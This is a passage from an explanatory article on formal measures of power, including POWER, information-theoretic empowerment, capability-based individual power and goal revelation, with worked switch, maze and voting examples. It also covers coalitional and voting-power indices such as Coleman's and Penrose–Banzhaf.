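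POWER also assumes that the agent acts optimally. In a talk posted on the forum LessWrong under his username, TurnTrout, Turner considers a person about to be shot by a dozen soldiers. Human brains are not secure systems, he argues, so some strange series of twitches would probably incapacitate everyone watching. An optimal policy would begin with those twitches, so the person about to die still has a great deal of POWER. The same problem arises with the prisoner who doesn't know the code to her cell. If the code is a fixed feature of the environment, the optimal policy enters it correctly the first time.

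Turner suggests replacing the optimal policy with whatever an algorithm of roughly human ability would do, given a goal and a history of observations. Ben Pace, an audience member, asked how to tell which plans such an algorithm would find. Turner proposed limiting its data or search time, but said he had no clean answer yet. The lack of an answer matters more for measuring people's power than for the theorems, which concern optimal agents in finite worlds.

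### Empowerment

The third measure leaves out goals. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed measuring how much information an agent's actions can carry into what happens later. A 2013 survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani, also called *Empowerment*, introduces the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. The same formula can apply to money in a bank account, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the sugar around a bacterium.

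The formula treats the world as a communication channel. The agent's action A is the message sent, and the later state S is the message received. The *entropy* of S, H(S) = −Σ p log₂ p, is the uncertainty about S in bits. H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows which action the agent took. The difference between the two is the *mutual information* I(A; S), and empowerment is the largest value it can take:

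empowerment = max I(A; S) = max [H(S) − H(S|A)].

The maximum is over all the ways of mixing the available actions, such as taking each equally often. Engineers call this maximum the *capacity* of a channel. The best mix is used only to score the situation, and the agent may behave differently.

Imagine a switch with two positions that obeys its user 9 times in 10 and otherwise ends up in the opposite position. Whichever position she chooses, the result is uncertain in the same way, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. So

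H(S|A) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits.

This quantity is the *binary entropy* of 0.1. The uncertainty about the final position can't exceed 1 bit, and it reaches 1 bit if she chooses the two positions equally often. The user's empowerment is therefore 1 − 0.469 ≈ 0.53 bits. If her choice has no effect on the switch, knowing her choice doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the final position, so H(S|A) = H(S) and her empowerment is 0 bits, even if the switch happens to be in the position she wants 97 per cent of the time.

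The figure of 0.53 depends on what happens when the switch fails. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) discusses an interface that works 9 times in 10 and otherwise ends in a failure that looks the same whatever the user wanted. If an observer can recognise the failure, they can tell from the result what the user chose 9 times in 10, so the result provides 0.9 bits of information about the choice. The following table compares the two kinds of failure.

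| How often the switch obeys | Failure gives the opposite position | Failure is a separate, recognisable result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 99% | 0.92 bits | 0.99 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.90 bits |
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 0.80 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits | 0.50 bits |

Capacity measures what is possible over many uses. At 0.53 bits, a user who sent messages with the switch, using a good error-correcting code, could send about 53 reliable yes-or-no answers per hundred uses. The score does not mean that she gets her way only about half the time. She gets it 90 per cent of the time, and someone who uses the switch once because she wants some light will care more about that figure.

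A switch that goes to the wrong position 9 times in 10 scores 0.53 bits, the same as one that goes to the right position 9 times in 10. A user who knows about the fault can usually get the position she wants by choosing the opposite one, but a user who doesn't know will usually get the wrong one. More generally, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that empowerment can be high even when a person can attain none of her goals.

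The first town's annual vote has an empowerment of about 1.35 bits over one year. The two outcomes it can force contribute 1 bit, the firm adds about 0.34 and the merger adds 0.004. The total is lower than the 1.58 bits we got by counting the firm as a full third option, because empowerment accounts for the firm's unreliability. The second town's vote has an empowerment of 0 bits.

In a world without chance, H(S|A) is zero, and empowerment is log₂ k, where k is the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. It then agrees with counting options and has the same difficulty with fine descriptions. The original version also counts only states that the agent's own sensors can tell apart. Salge and colleagues describe it as combining control with the ability to perceive that control. Under this version, a resident whose complaint changes a policy gains no empowerment from it if she never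 finds out. For measuring human power, it seems better to look at the state of the world itself, as some later versions do.

### Horizon and feedback

Most influence worth measuring takes more than one action, so researchers usually calculate empowerment over n steps. Salge and colleagues use a maze in which an agent can move north, east, south or west, or stay put. Over five steps it has 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences of actions, but many end in the same square. In the middle of a large open floor, the agent can reach 61 squares, which gives it an empowerment of 5.93 bits. At the closed end of a long corridor, it can reach only six, which gives it 2.58 bits.

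The result depends heavily on n. When n is 1, the closed end of a short corridor scores the same as the closed end of a long one. When n is large enough, an agent can get from any square of a connected maze to any other, so every square scores the same (6.64 bits in a maze of 100 squares). Turner and colleagues object that nothing in the theory determines n. In one of their examples, the score depends on whether n is odd or even, no matter how large n is. POWER avoids this by discounting the future gradually, although someone still has to choose γ.

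They also object that looking only at the final state ignores control over what happens along the way. One solution is to measure influence over the whole sequence of states, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do, but then trivial choices add up. If the model recorded each day's heating setting, the resident with a thousand heating levels would have more than 3,600 bits of choice over a year.

In the original, *open-loop* definition, the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. In a *closed-loop* version, the agent can see what has happened and adjust. Suppose the user of the unreliable switch must set it once and may then either set it again or leave it alone. If she has to decide on both moves beforehand, the second gives her no advantage, and she still has 0.53 bits of influence over the final position. If she can look after the first move, she sets the switch again only when it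 has gone wrong. She then succeeds 99 times in 100, which gives her 0.92 bits. People can usually see how things are going, so open-loop figures will tend to understate their power, especially where correcting mistakes matters most.

Feedback creates a technical problem, because influence now runs both ways. If a driver turns wherever her navigation system tells her to, her turns and its instructions share a lot of information, but she isn't controlling the instructions. Closed-loop versions therefore use *directed information*, which Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, write for n actions and n observations as

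I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to n.

Each term measures how much the actions so far improve the prediction of the latest observation, beyond what earlier observations already revealed. The sum of these terms, plus a corresponding sum for the flow from observations to actions, equals the ordinary mutual information between the two sequences. Abel and colleagues call an agent's capacity to be influenced by what it observes its *plasticity*, and prove that it equals the environment's empowerment over the agent. For a person who deals with the world mainly through an AI system, comparing the two directions might show who is steering whom. Plasticity isn't necessarily a weakness, since a user who corrects the switch is also responding to what she sees.

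Researchers have also developed variants that are easier to compute or better suited to helping people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes one variant, *effective empowerment*, as reflecting how efficiently an agent could move among the possible states.

### Real and believed control

Knowledge affects empowerment even when the physical situation stays the same. Suppose a light switch always works, but its wiring reverses at random from day to day. A user who can tell how it is wired today has 1 bit of control. For a user who can't tell, each position turns the light on half the time, so that user has 0 bits. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that average empowerment calculated with full knowledge of the state is at least as high as with partial knowledge, which is at least as high as with none.

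Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, illustrate this with a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze. One arm ends in cheese and the other in an electric shock, with even odds of either arrangement. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it can't leave. At the start, left and right each offer a half chance of cheese, so for the agent they count as a single action. With the cue, that makes two distinct actions, or 1 bit. After visiting the cue, the agent can predict a different result for each of its three actions, which gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If it goes straight into an arm instead, it has 0 bits from then on.

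The result partly depends on how the maze is described. In a standard software version, the agent also observes its own position, so all three actions have distinguishable results from the start and visiting the cue adds nothing. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest restricting the measure to observations the agent cares about.

They also distinguish *objective empowerment*, the control an agent could have in principle, from *subjective empowerment*, the control it thinks it has. The first is calculated from the real probabilities of the environment and the second from the probabilities the agent believes. The two are equal in their maze because they gave the agent correct beliefs, but elsewhere either can be larger. The prisoner with the combination lock has 1 bit of objective empowerment over her door, since one sequence of keys would open it and she could also leave it shut.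 Her subjective empowerment is practically zero because she doesn't know the sequence. In the second town, residents who hadn't heard that the charter had lapsed would have 1.35 bits of subjective empowerment from their vote but 0 bits of objective empowerment. A survey that asked people how much influence they had would measure subjective empowerment, so it might miss a loss of power that nobody had noticed.

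A second distinction in the same paper is between potential and actual empowerment. A footballer with the ball in front of an open goal could kick it anywhere, but if he only wants to score, he will kick it into the goal. Actual empowerment counts only the actions that remain after an agent's preferences narrow the choice, and it is always zero for an agent that always wants the cheese. Potential empowerment is the relevant measure here because people can have power without using it.

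The objective figure overstates the prisoner's power because it includes a code she doesn't know, and the misinformed voters' subjective figure is too high because it relies on a charter that no longer exists. A better measure of human power would take the actions people would choose based on their beliefs, and use the real probabilities to work out what would follow. The prisoner would then score almost nothing and the voters exactly nothing. Wilson and colleagues call what an agent can actually do *true empowerment*, but they have no working definition of it. Defining it would require knowing how people act when they want something, including the mistakes they make, and none of the three formulas contains that information.

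## How is the ability to attain goals scored?

We can account for people's mistakes by working out how likely a person would be to get each thing she might want if she tried in her usual, fallible way. Heitzig and Potham (2026) build a score for individual power from these probabilities in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They want AI systems to preserve the power of the people the systems deal with, without having to guess what those people currently want. But the score can describe anyone's situation, even if no AI system is involved.

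### Capability

In this approach, a *goal* is the set of all states in which the person would have what she wants. For example, "the light is on" includes every state in which the light is on, whatever else is true. The *goal family* is the list of goals that count toward the score. The person need not currently hold any of them.

A *behaviour model* supplies the information about how people act. For every goal and every state, it gives the probability of each action the person might take if she were pursuing that goal. Her *capability* C(s, g), which measures her prospects of attaining goal g from state s, then follows from three rules:

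- If s already belongs to g, then C(s, g) = 1.
- If s does not belong to g and nothing further can happen, then C(s, g) = 0.
- Otherwise, C(s, g) = γ E[C(s′, g)], where s′ is the next state, E is the average over chance and γ is the discount factor.

Capability is therefore the probability of reaching the goal, multiplied by γ for each step of delay. If γ = 0.9, a 50% chance of success two steps from now gives a capability of 0.9² × 0.5 ≈ 0.41.

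This is close to reachability, except that the person acts as the behaviour model predicts instead of following the best possible policy. So the prisoner who doesn't know the code to her cell has almost no capability to leave it. The model can also include false beliefs, such as the second town's trust in its lapsed charter, but the capabilities are still calculated from the real probabilities.

The average over chance also includes everyone else's behaviour. Heitzig and Potham average other people's behaviour over the goals those people might have and take the AI system's behaviour as given. Unlike a forceable outcome, a high capability can therefore depend on other people's goodwill or an AI system's cooperation.

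### From capabilities to bits

Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals in the family:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ.

The exponent ζ (zeta) makes unreliable goals count for less. It must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With ζ = 2, a goal that a person would attain 9 times in 10 counts as 0.81 of a goal, and one she would attain 1 time in 10 counts as 0.01. Someone who can attain k goals for sure and no others scores log₂ k bits, so in that case the score agrees with counting options.

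For the switch that ends up in the chosen position 9 times in 10, the two goals are "on" and "off", and we can ignore discounting. The sum is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62, and log₂ 1.62 is about 0.70 bits. The table compares this score with the scores at other levels of reliability, and with empowerment when a failure puts the switch in the opposite position.

| How often the switch obeys | Individual power, ζ = 1 | Individual power, ζ = 2 | Empowerment |
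|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 99% | 0.99 bits | 0.97 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 90% | 0.85 bits | 0.70 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 80% | 0.68 bits | 0.36 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits | −1 bit | 0 bits |

Individual power stays the same if failures are recognisable breakdowns, because only success counts. Unlike empowerment, it depends on whether a person knows that her switch usually goes to the wrong position. If she knows, she has 0.70 bits of power. If she doesn't know, she attains each goal only 1 time in 10, so her power is log₂ 0.02, or about −5.6 bits.

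Suppose the goals in both towns are the four arrangements that could be in place after the next vote. The first town's capabilities are 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.02, so its residents have log₂ 2.64 ≈ 1.40 bits. In the second town, the capability is 0.97 for the firm and 0.01 for each of the other arrangements, which gives −0.09 bits. The towns' empowerment was 1.35 and 0 bits, so the two measures nearly agree here.

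### Where the formula comes from

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, had already proposed this score, but they called their choice of the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary". In 2026 they derived the formula from seven axioms:

- Neutrality: only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to.
- Monotonicity: the score rises, without jumps, as any capability rises.
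- Independence: if two situations offer the same capability for some goal, its value has no bearing on which situation scores higher.
- Unreachable goals: adding a goal with a capability of 0 changes nothing.
- Reliability: moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises the score.
- Delay: multiplying all capabilities by the same factor never changes which of two situations scores higher.
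- Composition: if a person faces two unrelated choices, her score for both together is the sum of the separate scores.

By a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu, the first four axioms imply that I = F(Σ f(C)) for some increasing functions f and F. The other three axioms determine the forms of f and F.

The reliability axiom requires ζ to exceed 1. Suppose a person's capabilities for two goals change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3. Under the axiom, the score must rise. The plain sum (ζ = 1) stays at 1 and the sum of square roots (ζ = ½) falls from 1.41 to 1.38, but the sum of squares (ζ = 2) rises from 0.52 to 0.58.

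Heitzig and Potham motivate the axiom by comparing a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses, each of which decides between two further outcomes. With ζ = 1, both choices score 1 bit. With ζ = 2, the choice between coin tosses scores log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. They think the person choosing between certain outcomes should count as more powerful, which seems right if that person has a particular outcome in mind.

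The delay axiom then forces f to be a power function. If f(C) were C + C², for example, one certain goal would score 2, and two goals with capabilities of 0.6 each would together score 1.92. Halving all the capabilities would reverse the order, with scores of 0.75 and 0.78. Under a pure power such as C², halving every capability divides both sums by the same number, so the order can't change.

Finally, the score uses a logarithm because of the composition axiom. If a person would attain one goal with probability p and an unrelated one with probability q, she would attain both with probability pq, so the sums for the two choices multiply and their logarithms add. The scores add exactly only without discounting. Two one-step choices made at the same time share a single delay, so with γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2 the score for the pair is about 0.3 bits more than the sum of the separate scores.

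Several of the axioms behind this proof are open to dispute. Neutrality and independence bring back the problem of the red and blue buses, since a near-duplicate of an existing goal adds as much to the score as something new. Neutrality and reliability together can count the loss of an important ability as a gain in power. Suppose a town's residents have a 1 in 10 chance of removing their council if they try, and a 9 in 10 chance of getting the park benches painted the colour they want. A reform makes the colour certain and the removal impossible. The sum of squares rises from 0.82 to 1, so by this measure the town has gained power, and the same is true for every other ζ above 1. Anyone who rejects that result has to weight goals by their importance, which neutrality forbids.

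Six further axioms govern capability itself, but the discounted probability isn't the only rule that satisfies them. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this and choose the simplest rule that fits. The axioms would also permit a rule that values an even chance of success one step away at about 0.71, the square root of a half, before discounting. The deduction for unreliability therefore depends on the choice of rule as well as on ζ.

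### Negative power

Suppose a light switch has no effect and a coin toss decides whether the light goes on. The two goals, light on and light off, each have a capability of ½, so the sum of squares is ½ and the score is −1 bit. If the light always goes on instead, the capabilities are 1 and 0, and the score is 0 bits. The user has no control in either case, so the second case scores higher only because its outcome is predictable.

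Heitzig and Potham's main argument for ζ = 2 relies on such cases. With k possible outcomes, full control is worth log₂ k bits, and an even lottery that the person can't influence is worth (1 − ζ) log₂ k bits. They interpret full control as the person having all the power and nature having none, and the lottery as the reverse. The two scores are equally far from zero only if ζ = 2. Someone unconvinced by this symmetry argument could choose 1.5 or 3 without violating any axiom.

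A negative score can also cancel out a real choice. Suppose a person has a perfectly reliable light switch, worth 1 bit, and rain is as likely as not. If her possible goals are combinations such as "light on and rain", she has four goals, each with a capability of ½, and her score is log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits, even though she still fully controls the light. With ζ = 1, the weather would not affect her score, which seems right for a measure of control, but the reliability axiom rules that value out. Anyone using ζ = 2 should therefore be careful about including details in the goals that only chance can settle.

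Heitzig and Potham's own conditions rule out negative scores. They require every state to belong to at least one goal (coverage), so a goal containing the present state always contributes a capability of 1. The coin toss scores −1 bit only if the state before the toss belongs to no goal, as they tacitly assume when arguing for ζ = 2. If we add being in that state as a third goal, the score becomes log₂(1 + ¼ + ¼) ≈ 0.58 bits.

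### When more options lower the score

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a LessWrong post, describes a hypothetical AI that gives someone a remote control for the universe without telling her what the buttons do. She would not be very empowered, even though she could change almost anything by pressing a button.

Suppose the remote control has sixteen buttons, each reliably produces a different outcome, and she can press a button only once. If the buttons are labeled, her score is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If they aren't, she has a 1 in 16 chance of getting any outcome she might want. With ζ = 2, the sum is 16 × (1/16)² = 1/16 and her score is −4 bits. Her objective empowerment is 4 bits in both cases, because the buttons produce the same outcomes with or without labels. If she could undo each result and try again, she would learn what the buttons do and her capabilities would rise.

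Labels raise the score for every goal at once, so nobody has to know which button she will want. Heitzig and Potham concluded that an AI system designed to increase the score would generally label its buttons, and would commit in advance to responding to people's actions in certain ways. In their 2025 model, people expect the AI system to respond in the worst way it hasn't ruled out. They chose this assumption to give the system a reason to make commitments, and say it isn't meant to be realistic. The assumption would therefore be a poor basis for measuring how much power people actually have.

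Even with labels, a long menu invites mistakes. In Heitzig and Potham's main example, the person follows a *Boltzmann* rule, which makes her more likely to choose better options but leaves some chance of choosing any of them. If one of k options leads to her goal and the others don't, she picks the right one with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1),

where β measures how rational she is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfection. The following table uses β = 3 and ζ = 2.

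| Number of options | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 bits |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits |
| 10 | 69% | 2.25 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 50 | 29% | 2.08 bits |
| 200 | 9% | 0.75 bits |

The score peaks at k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is about 19 here and would be about 6 at β = 2. Empowerment would keep rising, since each additional option is another outcome that the person's actions can produce.

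This result follows from the formula, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that ζ exceeds 1. At ζ = 1, adding options never lowers the score, which approaches 4.3 bits as the menu grows. The second is that each wrong option added to the menu makes a mistake more likely. If the person chose wrongly one time in ten regardless of the menu's length, her score would be log₂ k − 0.30 bits, and more options would always help. Real menus probably range between these two cases. For example, a good catalogue lets a reader find one book among a million that she could not find in an unsorted heap. Heitzig and Potham allow β to differ from state to state, which could represent the effect of a catalogue, but someone would then have to measure β for each arrangement. The number 19 only illustrates the formula and does not estimate how many options people can handle.

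Slowing down can also be worthwhile when people might make mistakes. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person tells a robot to do either A or B, and gives the wrong answer one time in ten. If the robot obeys at once, her capability for each goal is 0.89 with γ = 0.99. If it asks her to confirm, and starts again whenever the two answers differ, her capability rises to 0.96 despite the delay. Asking for a second confirmation would reduce it slightly, because the extra delay would lower it by more than the further gain in accuracy would raise it.

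### Which goals belong in the family?

Heitzig and Potham recognise that the goal family can distort the score, since some goals come in many more variants than others and some are much broader. If we divide the town meeting into ten goals, one for each rulebook, and the residents choose the rulebook, the score rises as a count of options does. But if the town draws the rulebook by lot, each goal has a capability of only 0.1, and the same division lowers the score from 1 bit to log₂(1 + 10 × 0.01) ≈ 0.14 bits.

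As an alternative, they suggest making every state in the model a goal. That removes one choice, but the score then depends on how finely the model divides the world into states. It also includes credit for events that would happen anyway. For example, if a passenger can't get off a train that stops at eight stations, and being at each station is a goal, she will attain all eight goals. With little discounting, she has almost 3 bits of power even though she can't change anything. Her score is entirely luck in Barry's terms, in which capability is the sum of luck and decisiveness.

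Choosing goals so that no two can both come true avoids this problem. If nothing a person does affects the outcome, her capabilities then add up to at most 1 and her score can't exceed 0 bits. A positive score therefore proves that she has some influence. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham favoured a family of goals in which every possible course of events fulfils exactly one goal, so the passenger would score 0.

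A simple family of goals can be useful. In a small simulated world, Heitzig and Potham placed a person behind a locked door and counted every open floor square as a possible goal. They trained a robot to increase a long-term measure based on the person's power, without telling it where she wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. This was an easy test because the goals were all places, and access to places was what she lacked.

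### What an outcome reveals about a goal

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power with empowerment through a third quantity, *goal revelation*. Suppose an observer knows that a person has one of N goals, considers them equally likely, and watches what happens. Goal revelation is the average number of bits the observer learns about the person's goal. It is the mutual information I(G; ξ), where G is the goal and ξ (xi) is the sequence of states that follows. It can't exceed log₂ N, the observer's initial uncertainty.

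They prove a chain of bounds:

B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ empowerment.

B is a minimum level of revelation calculated from individual power. I(A → ξ) is the directed information from the person's actions to what follows, given how she actually behaves. The theorem requires mutually exclusive goals that the person hasn't already attained, so it drops Heitzig and Potham's coverage condition. It also allows ζ = 1.

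The proof of the first inequality has the observer guess that the person wanted whichever goal came true. This guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds, and the person's average chance of success is at least 2^I/N. *Fano's inequality*, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain an observer can remain about a question they usually answer correctly. So if people tend to attain their goals, an observer must be able to learn a good deal about those goals from what happens.

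The second inequality holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so the outcome can't reveal more about the goal than the actions convey. The third holds because empowerment is the maximum over all ways of behaving, and the person's actual behaviour is one of them.

Heitzig and Potham prove that for a perfectly rational person making a single choice, with every outcome as a goal and ζ = 1, individual power is at least as large as empowerment. The chain does not contradict this, because its lower bound is B, not individual power. For a choice between two goals that succeeds 9 times in 10, individual power is 0.85 bits at ζ = 1, and B is 0.53 bits. This value of B equals the empowerment of a switch whose failures give the opposite position, which is the least informative way of succeeding 9 times in 10.

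Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that Claude, Anthropic's language model, drafted the text and did the derivations while one of them directed the work. They also say they used other AI systems to look for errors. The inequalities rest on standard results, and readers can check the examples that follow by hand.

### Influence without attainment

High empowerment doesn't guarantee revelation or attainment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with an example in which an assistant decides which of two interfaces a person gets. Each of her possible goals is to enter one of four rooms, and she has three moves.

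With the first interface, the rooms are open. She can enter any of the four on any of the three moves, or stay outside, so there are 13 possible courses of events and her empowerment is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. With the second interface, the rooms are shut, but she has a board of seven toggle switches. She can flip one switch or wait on each move, so there are 8³ = 512 possible courses of events and her empowerment is 9 bits. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would therefore give her the board, with which she can attain none of her goals. Her individual power is 2 bits with the open rooms and minus infinity with the board, because the sum of her capabilities is then zero. Adding more toggles or more moves widens the gap in empowerment without limit.

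High empowerment can provably coexist with zero capability, but the toggles are worthless only under an assumption about which goals belong in the goal family. Three moves are enough to produce any of 64 patterns on the board. If we also counted each final pattern as a goal, the board would score 6 bits of individual power and the open rooms about 2.3. That goal family might be the better one for a musician whose board controlled notes.

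The other counterexample shows that revelation can stay high when attainment is zero. It takes the interface that works 9 times in 10 and otherwise ends in a recognisable failure, and swaps the results for two goals, so a person who pursues either one gets the other 9 times in 10. An observer who knows about the swap can identify her goal just as well as before, so revelation is 0.9 bits with both interfaces. But she attains her goal 90 per cent of the time with the original interface and never with the swapped one, so B falls from 0.53 bits to 0. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove the same result for any number of goals. An assistant that maximised revelation would therefore have no reason to undo the swap.

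This result depends on the behaviour model, in which the person presses the same button as before. If she noticed the swap and pressed the other one, her capability would return to 0.9. A score for the first day of use could therefore differ greatly from one for a month later.

### How often the measures agree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments, which were not designed to make the measures differ. Each environment had 50 states. In every state, a person chose once among eight actions, each with its own random probabilities of leading to each of five outcomes. Any of the five outcomes could be the person's goal, and she always took the action most likely to produce it. The researchers set ζ = 1 and ignored discounting.

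The chain held in all 50,000 states, as it had to if the proof and the code were correct. On average, empowerment was 0.59 bits, revelation was 0.50 bits and the bound B was 0.27 bits. Most of the observer's remaining uncertainty came from chance in the outcomes. A smaller part came from different goals leading the person to take the same action, which happened in about a third of the states.

Empowerment and revelation had the same best state in 57.8 per cent of the environments, and revelation and B did in 41.8 per cent. B rises whenever individual power does, so both are highest in the same state. Two unrelated measures would share a best state among fifty only 2 per cent of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate this level of agreement when they compare it to a coin flip. The misses were also usually small. On average, the state with the most individual power had higher revelation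 than about 96 per cent of the others. Empowerment and individual power ranked about 79 per cent of all pairs of states in the same order.

These environments favoured agreement between revelation and B, because every outcome was a goal, which ruled out useless toggles, and the person always knew which action served her best, which ruled out scrambled wiring. Even so, agreement fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew. Revelation and B ordered about 85 per cent of pairs the same way with three outcomes and four actions, but only about 78 per cent with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

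## How is the power of many people measured together?

The scores so far apply to one person, or to a town whose residents act as one. Real residents disagree, and they often don't know what their neighbours will do. To score many people at once, we can measure what they could bring about by acting together, or score each person separately and combine the scores. The same change can raise the score under one method and lower it under the other.

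The sociologist Talcott Parsons distinguished between *distributive* and *collective* power, a distinction Michael Mann took up in the first volume of *The Sources of Social Power* (1986). Distributive power is power that some people hold over others, so one person's gain is another's loss. Collective power is what people gain over nature or third parties by cooperating. An irrigation system gives a valley's farmers collective power, but it may also give whoever controls the sluices distributive power over them. A society's collective power can therefore grow while most of its members lose power.

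### What a group can force

A staircase has a switch at each end, and its lamp is on when the two switches are in matching positions. Ann and Ben each set one switch at the same moment, without seeing what the other does. Neither can force the lamp on or off alone, but together they can force either outcome, so as a pair they have 1 bit of power.

If we held Ben's switch fixed, we would credit Ann with full control of the lamp, and we could say the same of Ben if we held hers fixed. Pauly (2002), in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, describes this fault in models that treat agents in isolation. If one agent can bring about one state and another agent a different state, such a model doesn't specify what happens when both act at once. Pauly instead attaches a game to every state, and everyone's actions in that game together determine the next state.

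The standard tool for describing what groups can do in such a game is the *effectivity function*. *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory* (Moulin and Peleg, 1982) used it to study committees. For every group C, the function lists each set of outcomes X such that C can force the outcome to lie in X, whatever everyone else does. This is written X ∈ E(C). For the lamp, Ann's list contains only the set {on, off}, which rules nothing out. The list for Ann and Ben together also contains {on} and {off}. A group can force a particular outcome exactly when the set containing only that outcome is on the group's list. Pauly's *coalition logic* is a formal language for reasoning about such lists, in which [C]φ means that group C can make the statement φ true.

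The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) illustrates effectivity functions with the Treaty of Rome, under which the six founding members of the European Economic Community voted from 1958 to 1973. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. No country could force a result alone. France and Germany together could block a proposal, since the others had only 9 votes, but they couldn't pass one with 8. With Italy they had 12 votes and could force either result. Without Italy, they could force only rejection, so counting forceable outcomes gives them one option, or 0 bits, and misses the veto that the effectivity function records.

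Suppose two groups have no members in common. If one can force the outcome into a set X and the other can force it into a set Y, then together they can force it into the overlap of X and Y. Two such groups can therefore never force incompatible results, because the overlap would be empty. For example, if the residents of a town can force their council to stay, nobody else can force it out.

The order of moves matters too. If Ben sets his switch after seeing Ann's, he can force the lamp on or off by himself, so he gains a bit even though the wiring is the same. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) represents this kind of game by defining each of the second player's strategies as a rule that gives a response to every possible first move. A group's list can also change over time, so the coalition models in *Beyond Ability* (2026) give each state its own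 effectivity function. These models could represent a town that votes to abolish voting, since its residents can decide matters by vote in one state but not in the next.

### How easily a group can act

Under almost any voting rule, all the voters acting together can force either result, so the whole group's option set doesn't distinguish majority rule from a rule that requires unanimity. The sociologist James Coleman's *power of a collectivity to act* does distinguish them. It is the share of all possible subsets of voters that could pass a motion. The measure appears in Coleman (1968), *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, but is best known from a version he published in 1971.

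Three voters form eight subsets, including the empty one. Under majority rule, the three pairs and the full group can pass a motion, so the power to act is 4/8. Under unanimity, only the full group can, so the power to act is 1/8. These shares are also the probabilities that a motion passes if each voter is equally likely to favour or oppose it.

Coleman concluded that the United Nations Security Council was nearly immobilised from the start and that its enlargement reduced its power further. This was because few combinations of members could pass a substantive resolution. The Council originally had eleven members, and a resolution needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. Ignoring abstentions, 57 of the 2,048 possible combinations of members could pass one, or 2.8 per cent. After the Council grew to fifteen members and required nine votes, 848 of 32,768 could, or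 2.6 per cent.

He also noted that coalitions inside a body can raise or lower its power to act, depending on how strict the coalitions' own rules are. Suppose the body uses majority rule, and two of our three voters agree to vote yes only when both favour a motion. The body's power to act falls from 4/8 to 2/8. If the body requires unanimity, and the two agree to vote yes whenever either favours a motion, its power to act rises from 1/8 to 3/8.

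Coleman's number measures the power to act, which differs from the power to choose. A rule that passed every motion automatically would score 8/8, though nobody's vote would affect the result. A committee whose chair decides everything scores 4/8, the same as one with majority rule, so the measure doesn't show who holds the power.

### How much one vote counts

The *Penrose–Banzhaf index* measures each voter's power separately, as the probability that the voter decides the result when everyone else votes yes or no at random. With three voters and majority rule, the other two split half the time, so each voter's index is 0.5. Lionel Penrose proposed the index in 1946, and John Banzhaf arrived at it independently in 1965.

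This is Dahl's measure of power applied to a vote. If a motion passes with probability 0.75 when you vote for it and 0.25 when you vote against it, the index is the difference, 0.5. You are more likely to get your way than to decide the result, because the others may agree with you anyway. If the index is β, you get your way with probability (1 + β)/2, which is 0.75 here.

Under the Treaty of Rome, each large country's index on Commission proposals was 10/32, and the index for Belgium or the Netherlands was 6/32. Luxembourg's was zero, because its vote would matter only if the other countries' votes in favour totalled exactly 11, and each of those countries had an even number of votes. Luxembourg held one seventeenth of the votes but had no power over these proposals, and counting votes or any other resource would not show this. It had some power over other proposals, which needed 12 votes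 from at least four states, because it could be the fourth state when only the three large countries were in favour.

In large electorates, the index depends heavily on the assumption that people vote randomly. If 1,000,001 people vote and everyone else decides by tossing a fair coin, your chance of deciding the result is about 1 in 1,250. If each of the others instead votes yes with probability 0.51, your chance is about 1 in 10⁹⁰. The index is therefore more useful for describing the voting rules than for forecasting any actual election.

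### Combining individual scores

Heitzig and Potham combine their individual power scores, which count a person's attainable goals in bits, into one figure for a population:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I(s)).

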